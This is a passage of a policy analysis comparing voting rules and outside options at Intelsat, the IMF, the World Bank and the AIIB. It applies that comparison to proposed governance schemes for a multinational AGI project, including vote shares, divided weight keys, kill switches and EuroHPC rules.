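The Intelsat conference of 1969 had two advantages over a quota review. Everyone had called the 1964 shares temporary, so the United States could hardly treat its 61 percent as a permanent right. World Bank members, by contrast, start from their existing shares and have a legal right to defend them. The conference also reopened the whole arrangement, including who would manage the satellites, so the Americans could give up votes in return for six more years of guaranteed work for Comsat. The IMF's 2010 package combined quotas with Board seats in a similar way, but members have much less to trade in most reviews.

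### Lipscy's theory of outside options

Lipscy (2015), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, attributes the difference to the kind of work each institution does. He argues that competition changes the bargaining among an institution's members, much as it makes a firm lower its prices or improve its products. A dissatisfied member with good alternatives can credibly threaten to leave or to take its money elsewhere, which gives the other members a reason to grant it more influence. If it has no good alternatives, they can refuse and lose little.

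Lipscy expects the World Bank to adjust faster than the IMF because development aid is competitive in this sense, while crisis lending tends to stay with a single institution. He gives three reasons why crisis lending does so: the lender has to watch the whole world's financial system, it needs a lot of money at short notice, and it gives governments political cover for imposing unpopular conditions on a country in trouble.

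The IMF and the World Bank make a good test of Lipscy's theory because they have the same members and very similar rules but work in different fields. Lipscy reports that bargaining outcomes in the two have "diverged sharply", as his theory predicts. His main example is Japan's campaign in the 1980s for votes in line with the size of its economy, more Japanese staff and recognition of its ideas about development. Japan threatened to withhold money if it did not get them, and it achieved these aims much sooner at the Bank. Before 2008 it had 7.84 percent of the votes there, compared with about 6 percent at the IMF.

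Lipscy describes the internal rules of the IMF and the World Bank as identical, but the Bank requires a smaller majority to change voting shares. Some of the difference he attributes to competition may come from this lower threshold.

The United Nations Security Council also fits the theory, since a state that wants a permanent seat has no other council to join. Japan and Germany together paid about a fifth of the UN's regular budget in 2010, while China paid 3.2 percent and Russia 1.6 percent, yet only China and Russia have permanent seats. But the permanent members' veto over amendments to the UN Charter would explain the mismatch equally well.

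A threat to leave can also fail, because it gives a member influence only if the others would suffer from its departure. In 1926 the League of Nations proposed to give Germany a permanent seat on its Council, and Brazil and Spain, which had been refused the same status, announced they would withdraw. The other members offered them "semi-permanent" seats that depended on election. Spain changed its mind and stayed, but Brazil left for good and never got its permanent seat.

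### Intelsat before it had competitors

Lipscy's book also covers Intelsat, but the flexible voting shares there came well before most of the competition that, on a simple version of his theory, should have caused them. The members agreed on the yearly reset in 1971, when Intelsat carried nearly all international satellite traffic and Europe had no suitable rocket of its own. The Soviet Union launched a rival system, Intersputnik, also in 1971, but Forethought notes that it stayed small, and it was hardly a realistic choice for America's allies. Domestic and regional competitors came later. *Communication Breakdown?*, an article on Intelsat's privatisation, dates substantial private competition to the late 1980s.

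The theory can still explain the reset if members bargained over the alternatives they expected to have. The Europeans were likely to get their own rockets and satellites eventually, and everyone knew it. But some of their alternatives came from the renegotiation itself, since the permanent agreement gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems.

Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, offers a broader explanation based on bargaining power. Many theories of international institutions start from market failure, where states do badly because they can't coordinate. Krasner thinks that in communications, states mostly disagreed about who should benefit from coordination. They were choosing among points on the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements where neither side can gain without the other losing.

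Suppose a shared satellite system is worth 10 to the United States and Europe together. Without an agreement, the United States can get 4 from its own system and Europe can get 1. Both sides gain from any division that gives the United States more than 4 and less than 9. If they split the surplus of 5 equally, the United States gets 6.5 and Europe gets 3.5. Later, Europe learns to build satellites and could get 3 alone. The surplus from agreement is now only 3, and an equal split gives the United States 5.5 and Europe 4.5. Europe's share rises by 1 because both sides know it could build its own system, even though it hasn't built one.

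In Krasner's comparison of several kinds of communication, states never established common rules for radio broadcasting or remote sensing (observing the Earth from space), because power was very unequal and they disagreed about basic principles. They did establish rules for the radio spectrum and for telecommunications, where no state could settle the distribution alone, and these rules changed as national power changed. Intelsat fits this pattern well. The United States had the best technology but needed other countries' ground stations and their agreement on frequencies, and the terms it obtained became less favourable as the Europeans caught up.

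National power in general does not adequately explain voting shares in the IMF, where China's share has not changed since 2016 although its economy has kept growing. Lipscy's theory helps explain this because it takes into account what a country can do without the institution in that field. China can finance railways and ports by itself, but it would find it much harder to replace the IMF in a global financial crisis.

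### China's own development bank

China used its outside option when it founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which lends mainly for transport, energy and similar projects. Xi Jinping proposed it in October 2013, and it opened in Beijing in January 2016 with 57 founding members, including Britain, Germany and France. The United States and Japan did not join.

The AIIB's planned capital was $100 billion, of which members were to pay in $20 billion. That is close to the $23 billion that members have paid into the IBRD over its whole history, although the IBRD has also built up reserves and lends far more. China took almost $30 billion of the AIIB's capital and had about 26 percent of the votes when the bank opened, compared with less than 5 percent at the World Bank.

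Under the AIIB's Articles of Agreement, members can increase the capital, amend the Articles or elect the president only with 75 percent of all votes and the support of two thirds of the members. China holds more than 25 percent of the votes, so it can block any of these decisions alone. If the AIIB had increased the total votes by a little over 4 percent at the start and given all the new ones to other members, China would have lost its blocking share, but China would have had to agree to the change. The United States has the same kind of protection at the IMF, with a slightly larger margin.

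The timing suggests that slow reform elsewhere helped bring about the AIIB. When Xi proposed it, almost three years had passed since the IMF's governors approved a larger quota for China, and Congress had still not acted. The AIIB also fits Lipscy's observation that rising countries either press for reform or propose new institutions that suit them better.

But the timing is weak evidence of China's motive. The delayed IMF package concerned crisis lending, which the AIIB does not provide. The World Bank is the closer equivalent, and China had gained more there than any other member in the 2010 agreement. China also had large foreign reserves to invest and construction companies looking for work abroad, so it had reasons to want such a bank in any case. No plausible reform would have given it as much influence as it got at the AIIB. If the World Bank had set all its shares by the formula it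 later adopted, China would have had about 11 percent of the votes in 2020, less than half of its share at the AIIB. Faster reform might have made the AIIB less attractive to China, but it probably would not have prevented the bank's creation.

### Do the World Bank's stalled reviews refute the theory?

Once the AIIB opened, China clearly had an alternative to the World Bank, so Lipscy's theory predicts that the Bank's other members would try to keep China satisfied. At first they seemed to, since China gained by far the most votes in the 2018 agreement. But China gained nothing from the 2020 and 2025 reviews. It now has 5.71 percent of the votes at the Bank and 6.08 percent at the IMF, although the theory predicts that the Bank would be more accommodating than the IMF.

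The theory does allow for this outcome. Lipscy writes that an institution in a competitive field must adjust or "risk irrelevance", so the Bank may be gradually losing importance because of its rigidity. In INET's *Why the World Bank's Governance Reform Is Stuck* (2025), a short version of their working paper, Vestergaard and Wade warn that another failure could lead emerging powers to put more of their money into alternative institutions. This would support Lipscy only if it happened within a reasonable period. Because the theory is consistent with both quick adjustment and slow decline, it is hard to refute without a prediction of how long the decline should take.

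The United States also has outside options. It can give aid directly or through other organisations, and could threaten to reduce its support for the World Bank if China gained too much. According to the theory, a dissatisfied member has more influence when its alternatives are good, and that member can be the largest shareholder. The other members then have to decide whose departure would hurt more, and many of them seem to worry more about the United States. INET reports that many European governments quietly support the American position because they don't want to upset Washington.

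China is also unlikely to leave. It can remain a member, keep its votes and lend additional money through the AIIB, which makes the AIIB easy to use as an alternative but less valuable as a threat. Japan's threat in the 1980s was more direct, because it could refuse to pay contributions that the other members wanted.

The two stalled reviews therefore count against the claim that competition alone makes an institution adjust. They count less against the weaker claim that good alternatives help a member whose demands the others can tolerate. Lipscy's evidence from Japan still stands, but the United States did not regard Japan as a strategic rival.

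### Allies and rivals

The members that gained votes at Intelsat were mostly American allies. Europeans and Americans quarrelled over contracts and management, but the United States did not fear that a larger European share would help an enemy. The Soviet Union was not a member in the years when the shares moved most, so Intelsat did not have to decide whether to give a rival more votes.

Japan's rise was similar. In a memo, Lipscy (2020) describes Japan as largely a reformist power since the Second World War, which joined an American-led order with some real grievances and tried to change it from within. The World Bank let Japan become its second-largest shareholder. China has a larger economy and a larger gap between its actual and calculated shares, but remains behind Japan. According to INET, the United States considers any meaningful increase in China's share unacceptable.

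An alliance with the United States does not ensure that a country's voting share keeps up with its economy, though. Germany, Italy and Japan were all American allies for most of the half century in which their IMF voting shares lagged behind their economies. Rivalry with the United States also can't explain some of the oddest figures at the World Bank, because the countries involved are not its strategic rivals. Vestergaard and Wade point out that Argentina has more shares than Indonesia, whose economy is almost three times as large, and that Saudi Arabia has nearly two and a half times as many shares as Turkey, although the Saudi economy is smaller. Such gaps persist mainly because any correction needs a large majority and would reduce some members' voting shares.

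Intelsat had a promised renegotiation, an automatic reset of voting shares and rising members that were allies, and it later faced strong competition. Three organisations are too few to show which of these factors mattered most.

Comparisons that hold some things constant are more useful, but each has a flaw. Comparing Intelsat before and after 1973 shows the effect of the reset rule, but the whole treaty changed at the same time. Comparing Japan's experience at the IMF and the World Bank suggests that outside options matter, but the two institutions have different thresholds. Comparing Japan with China at the World Bank suggests that rivalry matters, but China's claim is also much larger. China would need about six more percentage points of the capital to reach its calculated share, and the other members would resist giving up that much to anyone.

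The reset rule is the best supported of these explanations because it is set out clearly in the treaty. Rivalry is the most likely reason the United States would refuse such a rule at the IMF or the World Bank today. At Intelsat in 1971, it could expect to lose votes to countries it trusted, but an automatic reset at the IMF would now shift votes mostly to China.

### The case for a fixed veto

The best defence of the American veto at the IMF is that it keeps the largest contributor paying. The IMF would lose far more if the United States left than it loses from outdated shares. A member that supplies a sixth of the money has good reason to fear that the others might amend the Articles, sell the gold or change the quotas against its will. A fixed veto removes that fear even if the member's economy declines, so the member has less reason to leave while it is still strong.

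The UNESCO case supports this argument, since the United States left after the other members refused to protect major contributors. An American official predicted that the withdrawal would speed up reform, but Lipscy writes that serious reform began only in 1999, fifteen years later. The United States has stayed in the IMF, even under an administration that left dozens of other international bodies. Lipscy notes that American influence in the IMF brings more support for American allies in economic crises and less risk for American interests abroad.

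The delays in Congress are harder to reconcile with this defence. The United States held up the doubling of quotas for five years after 2010, and by October 2026 it had held up the next increase for almost three. It remained a member and left its existing quota in place, so the veto may well have helped to keep it in the IMF. But the veto did not make it provide new money on time, and it made waiting less risky because the American share could not fall while Congress did nothing. If the other members could have met the threshold on their own, the United States would have lost its veto by waiting, and Congress would have had a strong reason to pay.

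Defenders of the veto could answer that Congress might have let the share fall and lost interest in the IMF. No case rules this out. At Intelsat, Comsat kept investing for decades after the United States lost its veto, but it was earning a commercial return and needed the satellites for its own business. The World Bank is a closer comparison. The United States cannot block loans or new shares there by itself and has often been outvoted on loans, yet it is still the largest shareholder. But it can still veto amendments, so the Bank doesn't show what would happen if the United States had no veto at all.

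The debate in Congress over the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB) suggests a narrower defence. Opponents of larger quotas want to keep the American veto over the use of NAB credit. They are asking for control over how the IMF uses American money, which a contributor could in principle have without controlling how many votes China gets.

If other members can dilute the United States' voting share without its consent, they can eventually take away the votes that protect its money. The United States accepted that risk at Intelsat, but it got several more years of guaranteed work for Comsat and a refund of capital as its share fell.

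## Voting rules proposed for a shared AI project

As of October 2026, no group of states is publicly known to be building frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) through a shared project. Bostrom (2025) observed in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that no international organisation or national government was openly building it in mid-2025. Private companies still lead the field. The voting rules below therefore come from untried proposals, except those of EuroHPC, a European body that buys supercomputers.

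### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a treaty organisation, modelled on Intelsat, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. He calls the note work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, but it contains enough numbers to calculate who would control the project.

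MacAskill proposes nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the semiconductor supply. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance for chips, to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries and private investors, including companies worth more than $1 trillion, could buy equity. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more AI companies to do the work.

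| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it has not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. Half of the reserved 10 percent would be divided equally among these countries and half by population. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9 percent. MacAskill ties votes to equity, which suggests that these countries would get votes with their shares. But he also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and a country can be in good standing without being a member.

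The United States could decide ordinary matters alone, because these need only a simple majority. MacAskill concedes in the footnotes to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, that this arrangement underrepresents most of humanity. He assumes that the project cannot succeed without the United States and that the United States would not accept less influence.

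Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These decisions include which goals and limits to build into the AI, when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model.

### Who could block a major decision

If all the equity carries votes, a group needs more than a third of the votes to block a major decision. The United States has 52 percent, so it can block one alone, but it needs another 14.7 percent to pass one. The eight other founders have 15 percent, which brings the founders' total to 67 percent, a third of a percentage point more than they need. All the other members together have 33 percent, a third of a point too little to block a decision.

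The second requirement is a headcount. At least six of the nine founders (two thirds) must agree, so any four can block a decision, however few votes they have. The eight smaller founders average less than 2 percent of the votes each, so four of them would typically hold about 7.5 percent.

The plain-English draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix keeps the two-thirds majority but omits the founders' condition. The omission is probably an oversight, since he presents the draft as a more detailed version of the same proposal, but it would change who controls the project.

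| Opponents of a major decision | Votes | Can they block under the main proposal? | Can they block under the draft treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes | Yes |
| Any four of the other founders | about 7.5% | Yes | No |
| All eight other founders | 15% | Yes | No |
| All members except the founders | 33% | No | No |
| The eight other founders and all later buyers | 38% | Yes | Yes |

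Under the draft treaty, the United States could win a vote without any of its allies. For example, if a single country had bought 15 of the 23 percent on sale, the United States could win with that country's support even if all eight other founders were opposed. To block the United States, opponents would need almost 70 percent of the votes it did not hold.

The draft also lists treaty amendments as major decisions, so the United States and one large buyer could together change the division of equity or the voting rule. The World Bank's members are better protected because some of their rights can change only if every member agrees.

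Neither list of major decisions includes the budget or the size of training runs. These would apparently need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. The draft requires a two-thirds majority for a "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety conditions for developing more capable models, but it doesn't specify what happens if the members cannot agree on one.

The draft's list also omits two decisions about training outside the project. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and the project could change that limit. Unless members treated these decisions as "enforcement", which is on the list, the United States could approve training by its own companies and refuse everyone else's.

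### How sales to companies would raise the American share

MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Founders would invest in proportion to their equity, so the eight smaller ones would together have to contribute $150 billion to such a run, and later buyers $230 billion. He would let private investors buy non-voting equity, to raise more capital and make the plan more acceptable to business.

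Equity without votes drops out of the count, so every country's voting share rises when a company buys some. If *c* is the percentage of equity that carries no votes, the United States has

voting share = 52 ÷ (100 − *c*)

The next table assumes that countries buy whatever part of the 23 percent private investors do not.

| Equity sold to private investors | American voting share | American voting share if the reserved 10 percent has no votes |
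|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| 5% | 54.7% | 61.2% |
| 10% | 57.8% | 65.0% |
| 15% | 61.2% | 69.3% |
| 20% | 65.0% | 74.3% |
| 23% | 67.5% | 77.6% |

The United States would have two thirds of the votes once private investors held 22 percent of the equity. If the reserved equity carried no votes, this would happen once private investors held only 12 percent, about half of the equity on sale. Under the draft treaty, the United States could then make every major decision alone, including amendments. With the founders' condition in place, it would still need the support of five other founders.

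The same problem would exist on the first day. Before anyone had bought the 23 percent, only the holders of the other 77 percent could vote, and the United States would again have 67.5 percent of the votes. It would lose its two-thirds majority after other countries had bought slightly more than 1 percent, or 11 percent if the reserved equity did not vote.

Whether the United States needs any allies depends on what the treaty measures the two thirds against. If the treaty required two thirds of all equity, including the part without votes, the United States would always need another 14.7 percent from other countries. Sales to companies would then make decisions harder to pass. With 23 percent in private hands, the eight smaller founders could together block a decision, since the United States and the countries in good standing would have only 62 percent. Another solution would be to cap the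 American vote at 52 percent and redistribute the excess, as Intelsat did above 40 percent.

### Kill switches and divided keys

The smaller founders' votes would be of little use if the United States could take the finished AI and ignore them. Half of the project's computing power would be on American territory, so MacAskill proposes to encrypt the AI model's weights, divide them among the founders and require two thirds of the founders to agree before anyone can decrypt them.

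He suggests using Shamir's secret sharing. If six of the nine founders must agree, the method hides a key in a random polynomial of degree five and gives each founder one point on its curve. Any six points determine the curve and reveal the key, but five reveal nothing about it. This enforces the founders' condition mathematically, because four founders could keep the weights locked by refusing to cooperate. But a model normally has to be decrypted to run, and whoever controls the data centre then may be able to copy it.

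The leaders of all founding members would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. MacAskill doesn't specify whether one founder could use them alone. If a single founder could, New Zealand would have a veto over the whole project, however small its voting share. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches and mentions a milder version, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own.

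Bostrom describes a more flexible system in which several countries each hold a key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which keep running as long as enough messages arrive. If nine countries hold keys and the data centres need at least four messages, six countries would have to stop sending to shut the data centres down. Changing the required number changes the size of the blocking minority, as with a voting threshold. Countries can use the system only to halt work, so it protects a minority against seizure of the project but does not help that minority get anything built.

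### The interim term

The draft treaty is explicitly interim. Members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI being developed or by 2045, whichever is sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether a system counted as AGI.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* supports the time limit because the first project to develop AGI might gradually turn into something like a world government, so its founders should not fix its constitution in advance. The note also favours giving each country in the coalition fixed voting power rather than one vote per country or per person.

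The draft includes an interim term modelled on Intelsat's but, unlike Intelsat's agreement, does not require anyone to prepare a report or call a conference. It also does not specify who would appoint the expert committee, what majority would be needed to adopt the definitive arrangements, or whether the old shares would continue if the members failed to agree. If the new arrangements counted as an amendment, the United States could block them.

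Timing is a harder problem. At Intelsat, the Europeans could expect to be stronger by the time they renegotiated. But a country that controls the first AGI might be far stronger after five years, and it would then have to keep its promise to share power just when it least needed partners. This is a severe form of Fearon's commitment problem, because the shift in power could be both large and rapid.

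Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledged part of this problem in their 2025 report on Intelsat for Forethought. At Intelsat, the United States gave up later influence in exchange for early control. They wrote that it might be less willing to do this for an AI project if it expected its dominance to grow. The smaller founders would have to rely on the divided keys and kill switches to keep their bargaining power until the renegotiation. These are also the most technically uncertain parts of the plan, and MacAskill thinks the United States might refuse one of them.

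### Why Hadshar and MacAskill chose Intelsat

People who propose a shared AI project usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Hadshar and MacAskill argue that Intelsat is also a useful comparison because governments and companies will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. Through Intelsat, several countries jointly built a system with both commercial and strategic value. It reached global coverage in 1969, five years after its founding.

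They also value the speed of the interim agreement, which came only two years after the American law of 1962, and its balance between American control and allied influence. The American government used Intelsat to promote the type of satellite it wanted, and they hope a shared AI project could similarly favour safer and more useful kinds of AI.

They concede four main differences between satellites and AGI.

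- **The benefits are much larger.** They put today's satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion. They think this could make agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth a lot. It also makes it more important to share the benefits with countries and people outside the project.
- **AGI matters more to the military.** It could help with intelligence, cyberattacks, drones and weapons research, so the United States would be less willing to share it, and its export laws might forbid sharing some of it.
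- **Governments have been less involved.** They paid for much of the early satellite research, whereas private companies lead AI development and own almost all the chips.
- **The United States depends more on its allies.** It relies on Taiwan and the Netherlands for chips and the machines that make them, which gives allies more bargaining power but could slow the talks.

The last difference is in the members' outside options. In his 2026 note, MacAskill suggests the allies could threaten to withhold chips or machines, sell them to China, or build their own AGI as Europe built Airbus to compete with Boeing. He admits such threats are unlikely now but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close. If the threats are credible, the eight smaller founders could probably bargain for more than 15 percent of the votes; otherwise, the United States has less reason to accept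 the founders' condition.

Hadshar and MacAskill do not claim that a multilateral project is the right way to develop AGI. MacAskill still tentatively favoured one in 2026, but he had become more hesitant. He had come to think it more likely that AI systems improving their own software would cause only modest acceleration, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to make AI do what people want. Both changes in his view weaken the case for concentrating development in one place.

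### The danger of spreading the technology

A shared project could also spread the technology it is supposed to control. More members mean more officials, engineers and buildings from which a spy could steal the model weights. Intelsat's members had free access to all its inventions and technical information, which helped the Europeans to catch up. A similar right in an AI project could give many governments what they need to build dangerous systems.

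Bostrom raises the same problem about a CERN for AGI, whose staff would come from many countries and might have diplomatic protection. Physicists at CERN have little need for secrecy, but an AI project might need to keep its models and methods secret until they were safe to use.

MacAskill proposes sharing control and profits without sharing all of the project's knowledge. Few countries would be founders, and each would hold only an encrypted part of the model weights. Others could use the models through a restricted online service. To discourage competition, countries in good standing would receive benefits that they would lose if they trained large models without permission. Hadshar and MacAskill add that some spread may be desirable because it prevents one country from having all the power.

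This answer is reasonable for governments that keep their promises, but it protects less against theft. The voting rule gives some protection against deliberate releases. Publishing the model weights is a major decision, so the United States or any four founders could block it, and a deadlock would keep the weights secret. Under the draft treaty, only the United States could be sure of blocking a release, and if private investors held enough of the equity, the United States could publish the weights alone.

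### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom would rather use ordinary companies than create a treaty organisation. In his open global investment model, one or more corporations develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world can buy shares in them. He thinks this already resembles the present situation, since investors anywhere can buy shares in some leading AI companies.

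A company can give different classes of shares different numbers of votes. Bostrom's example has three classes, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class. The other two might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI, and the third could go to founders. He would also let rival powers invest, perhaps with a cap of, say, 20 percent for any one country.

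Suppose the company issues a million shares in these classes.

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900,000 | 1 | 90.0% | 31.1% |
| B | 99,000 | 10 | 9.9% | 34.3% |
| C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 34.6% |

Owners of class C shares get a thousandth of the profits but more than a third of the votes, enough to block any decision that needs two thirds. A limit on shareholding therefore doesn't limit influence unless it also applies to votes. A country that used its full 20 percent limit to buy class A shares would be a large investor with only 6.9 percent of the votes.

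Bostrom gives several reasons for preferring a company. Property law is older and better tested than any new treaty, and a company can start at once. Wealthy and powerful people in many countries would own part of the project, so they would resist a government that tried to seize it. He also argues that broad shareholding would be fairer than a purely American project. He estimates that world share ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96.

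That comparison is less helpful against MacAskill's proposal, in which many governments would hold equity for their populations. It also measures ownership rather than voting power, and special share classes can concentrate votes among far fewer shareholders.

A bigger weakness is that shareholders cannot outvote the host country's government. If the company is American, the United States can block a product release or stop the company's research without owning any shares. Bostrom notes that American reviews of foreign investment can already restrict foreign investors' voting rights. He proposes that the United States promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares, and he suggests spreading data centres across several countries. Other members of MacAskill's project would also be subject to the American government's power, but the project's treaty would at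 least require the United States to share some decisions with them.

Bostrom accepts that China might be more willing to give up its own AGI programme for an intergovernmental project than for an American company, but he sees little chance of either at present.

### A CERN for AGI

Bostrom also considers a "CERN for AGI", which could be limited to Western allies or global. He thinks it might treat countries more equally than a national project would and be more acceptable to other great powers. But it would need a lot of public money, might develop AI slowly, and would not by itself stop companies or governments from competing with it. He does not propose a voting rule for it.

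CERN's Council gives each member state one vote, although richer states pay more. If MacAskill's nine founders adopted that rule, the United States would have 11 percent of the votes while supplying most of the money, and any five of the others could outvote it by simple majority. The smaller founders would be much safer than under weighted voting. But the United States has usually insisted on weighted votes where it pays the most, as at the IMF and Intelsat, so it would probably rather build AGI alone than accept one vote. A CERN-style project could avoid that problem by leaving out the United States, but much of the leading work takes place there.

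### How EuroHPC ties votes to contributions

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) already allocates votes on shared computers according to contributions. It buys supercomputers with money from the European Union (EU) and participating states, which include all EU members, Norway and Iceland. Its rules are in a July 2021 regulation published on EUR-Lex.

The Governing Board first tries to reach consensus and votes only if it can't. The 2021 text gives half of the votes to the EU, represented by the European Commission, and half to the states. The method of dividing the states' half among them depends on the decision.

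| Decision | How the states' half is divided | Majority required |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative budget, staff and new members | Equally | The EU and half of the states' votes |
| Plans to buy supercomputers and the choice of hosts | EU member states only | The EU and 55 percent of those states, with 65 percent of their population |
| Tenders for one supercomputer, and its later transfer, sale or closure | In proportion to contributions to that supercomputer | 75 percent of all votes |
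| Research programmes | Equally at first, then as for buying plans | The EU and 55 percent of the states' votes, then the majority used for buying plans |

The EU alone can block any of these decisions, but it needs other members' votes to pass one. Absent members still count in the total when the Board applies the 75 percent rule, as they do for special majorities at the IMF.

Suppose three states contribute €60 million, €30 million and €10 million to a supercomputer. The EU has half of the votes, and the states share the other half in proportion to their contributions, so they have 30, 15 and 5 percent. The EU and the first state together have 80 percent and can pass a decision. The EU and the other two states have only 70 percent, which is not enough. Any state that pays more than half of the states' contribution to a supercomputer can therefore veto its tenders and eventual sale.

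Contributions in kind count only if an independent expert or auditor has certified them in advance. Votes are calculated separately for each supercomputer, so a state can have a veto over one and no votes on another. Some countries that had helped pay for earlier machines and then left EuroHPC kept their votes on those machines. Only the states' half of the votes depends on contributions, since the EU has 50 percent whatever it pays.

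In January 2026 the Council of the European Union added rules for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for developing and running advanced AI models. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU can pay up to 17 percent of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure, or promise to buy computing time of the same value. One or more participating states must at least match the EU's contribution. A consortium, which can include private companies, pays the remaining capital cost and the running costs.

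For a gigafactory with €4 billion of computing infrastructure, the EU could contribute up to €680 million. If the states contributed the same amount, the consortium would have to provide the other €2.64 billion. The EU and the states would each get 17 percent of the computing time, because the regulation makes their access proportional to their contributions.

The public funders also get control over a few important decisions. Each gigafactory must have a public governance body made up of the Commission and the states that help pay for it. The consortium runs the centre, but it needs this body's prior approval for:

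- agreements giving access to foreign organisations that might raise security concerns;
- major changes in ownership, finances or control, including moving critical assets out of the EU;
- any significant change in the gigafactory's strategic purpose.

The regulation leaves the composition and working methods of each gigafactory's governance body to a separate agreement, so voting rules could differ between gigafactories. Governments that together supplied about a third of the capital could thus block a sale to a foreign owner without voting on daily business.

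A gigafactory is a shared facility rather than a shared AI project. The regulation allows the EU to give some of its computing time to European teams, chosen through a competition, that build open frontier models. Those teams would decide how to train their models, and the governments that paid for the computers would have no vote on when to release the models.

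## Comparing reset rules for an AI project

This invented example compares rules for changing members' votes in an AI project jointly funded by four states, A, B, C and D. At the start, A contributes 60 percent of the funding, B and C 15 percent each, and D 10 percent. After five years, A contributes 30 percent, B 40, C 20 and D 10. Major decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, need at least two thirds of the votes, so opponents need more than a third to block one.

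A's share can fall this far even if A doesn't cut its spending. If A pays 60 in both years while the total budget doubles from 100 to 200, its share drops from 60 to 30 percent.

### Three rules over five years

The first rule fixes votes in the treaty at the founding contributions, and members can change them only with 85 percent of the votes. The second resets votes every year to match contributions. The third does the same, but it caps any member at 40 percent and divides the excess equally among the others, as Intelsat did. It also includes a looser version of Intelsat's override: all members but one can pass a decision, regardless of their combined share of the votes.

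| Rule | Votes of A, B, C, D at the start | Who can block alone | Votes after five years | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 60, 15, 15, 10 | A | 60, 15, 15, 10 | A |
| Yearly reset | 60, 15, 15, 10 | A | 30, 40, 20, 10 | B |
| Yearly reset with cap and override | 40, 21.7, 21.7, 16.7 | Nobody | 30, 40, 20, 10 | Nobody |

With fixed shares, B ends up paying 40 percent of the costs for 15 percent of the votes. A can block any correction, and so can any two of the others. B cannot block one alone, because A, C and D together hold exactly the 85 percent needed to pass it. A can also pass any major decision with a single partner, even D.

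The yearly reset moves the veto from A to B. If contributions change by equal steps, both have a veto in at least one year.

| Year | A | B | C | D | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 15 | 15 | 10 | A |
| 1 | 54 | 20 | 16 | 10 | A |
| 2 | 48 | 25 | 17 | 10 | A |
| 3 | 42 | 30 | 18 | 10 | A |
| 4 | 36 | 35 | 19 | 10 | A and B |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | B |

A's power to pass decisions shrinks well before it loses its veto. By year two, it needs either B or both C and D to pass a decision. In year five, A can still block a decision with any one partner, and B can pass one only with A or with both C and D.

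The third rule removes the veto from the first day. A's 40 percent is more than a third, but B, C and D together can override it. At the start no two members can reach two thirds, since even A and B have only 61.7 percent together. Every major decision therefore needs three of the four members, as if each had one vote. After five years A and B together have 70 percent and can outvote C and D.

With only four members, it is easy to get all but one to support an override. In a project with nine founders, an override would need eight of them, and the weighted votes would matter much more.

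All of this assumes that A declines, but in AI the largest member might pull further ahead. If A's contribution rose to 70 percent, the yearly reset would let it make every major decision alone. Fixed shares would hold its vote at 60 percent, and the cap would hold it at 40. Smaller members who ask for a reset because they expect to catch up could lose influence if A pulls further ahead instead.

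### Would A sign?

A would gladly sign the first rule, but B has little reason to keep paying under it. Suppose that in year five, when the budget is 200, B cuts its contribution until its share of the budget matches its 15 percent of the votes. The budget falls to about 141. A then has to decide whether keeping its veto is worth losing almost 30 percent of the project's money, which depends on how much it needs B.

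A might well accept the second rule if it trusted B or expected the most important decisions to come in the first four years. It could also buy back its veto later. In year five, A contributes 30 and the others contribute 70, with the total scaled to 100. If A raised its contribution to just over 35, it would have more than a third of the votes. B could respond by paying more too, which would help the project's budget. But if B is a rival that A expects to keep growing, the option to buy back its veto probably won't reassure A much.

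The third rule is the hardest for A to accept, because A would pay 60 percent of the costs and the members paying the other 40 percent could publish the weights against its will. If A capped its share of the budget at 40 percent and the others paid the same as before, the budget would shrink by a third.

The United States accepted a cap and an override at Intelsat, but only after more than eight years with a veto. A could ask for the same order here, with the third rule taking effect in year four, for example. It could also ask the others to exempt the publication of model weights from the override. That seems fair, because members can reverse a refusal to publish the next year but can never recall published weights.

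### What counts as a contribution

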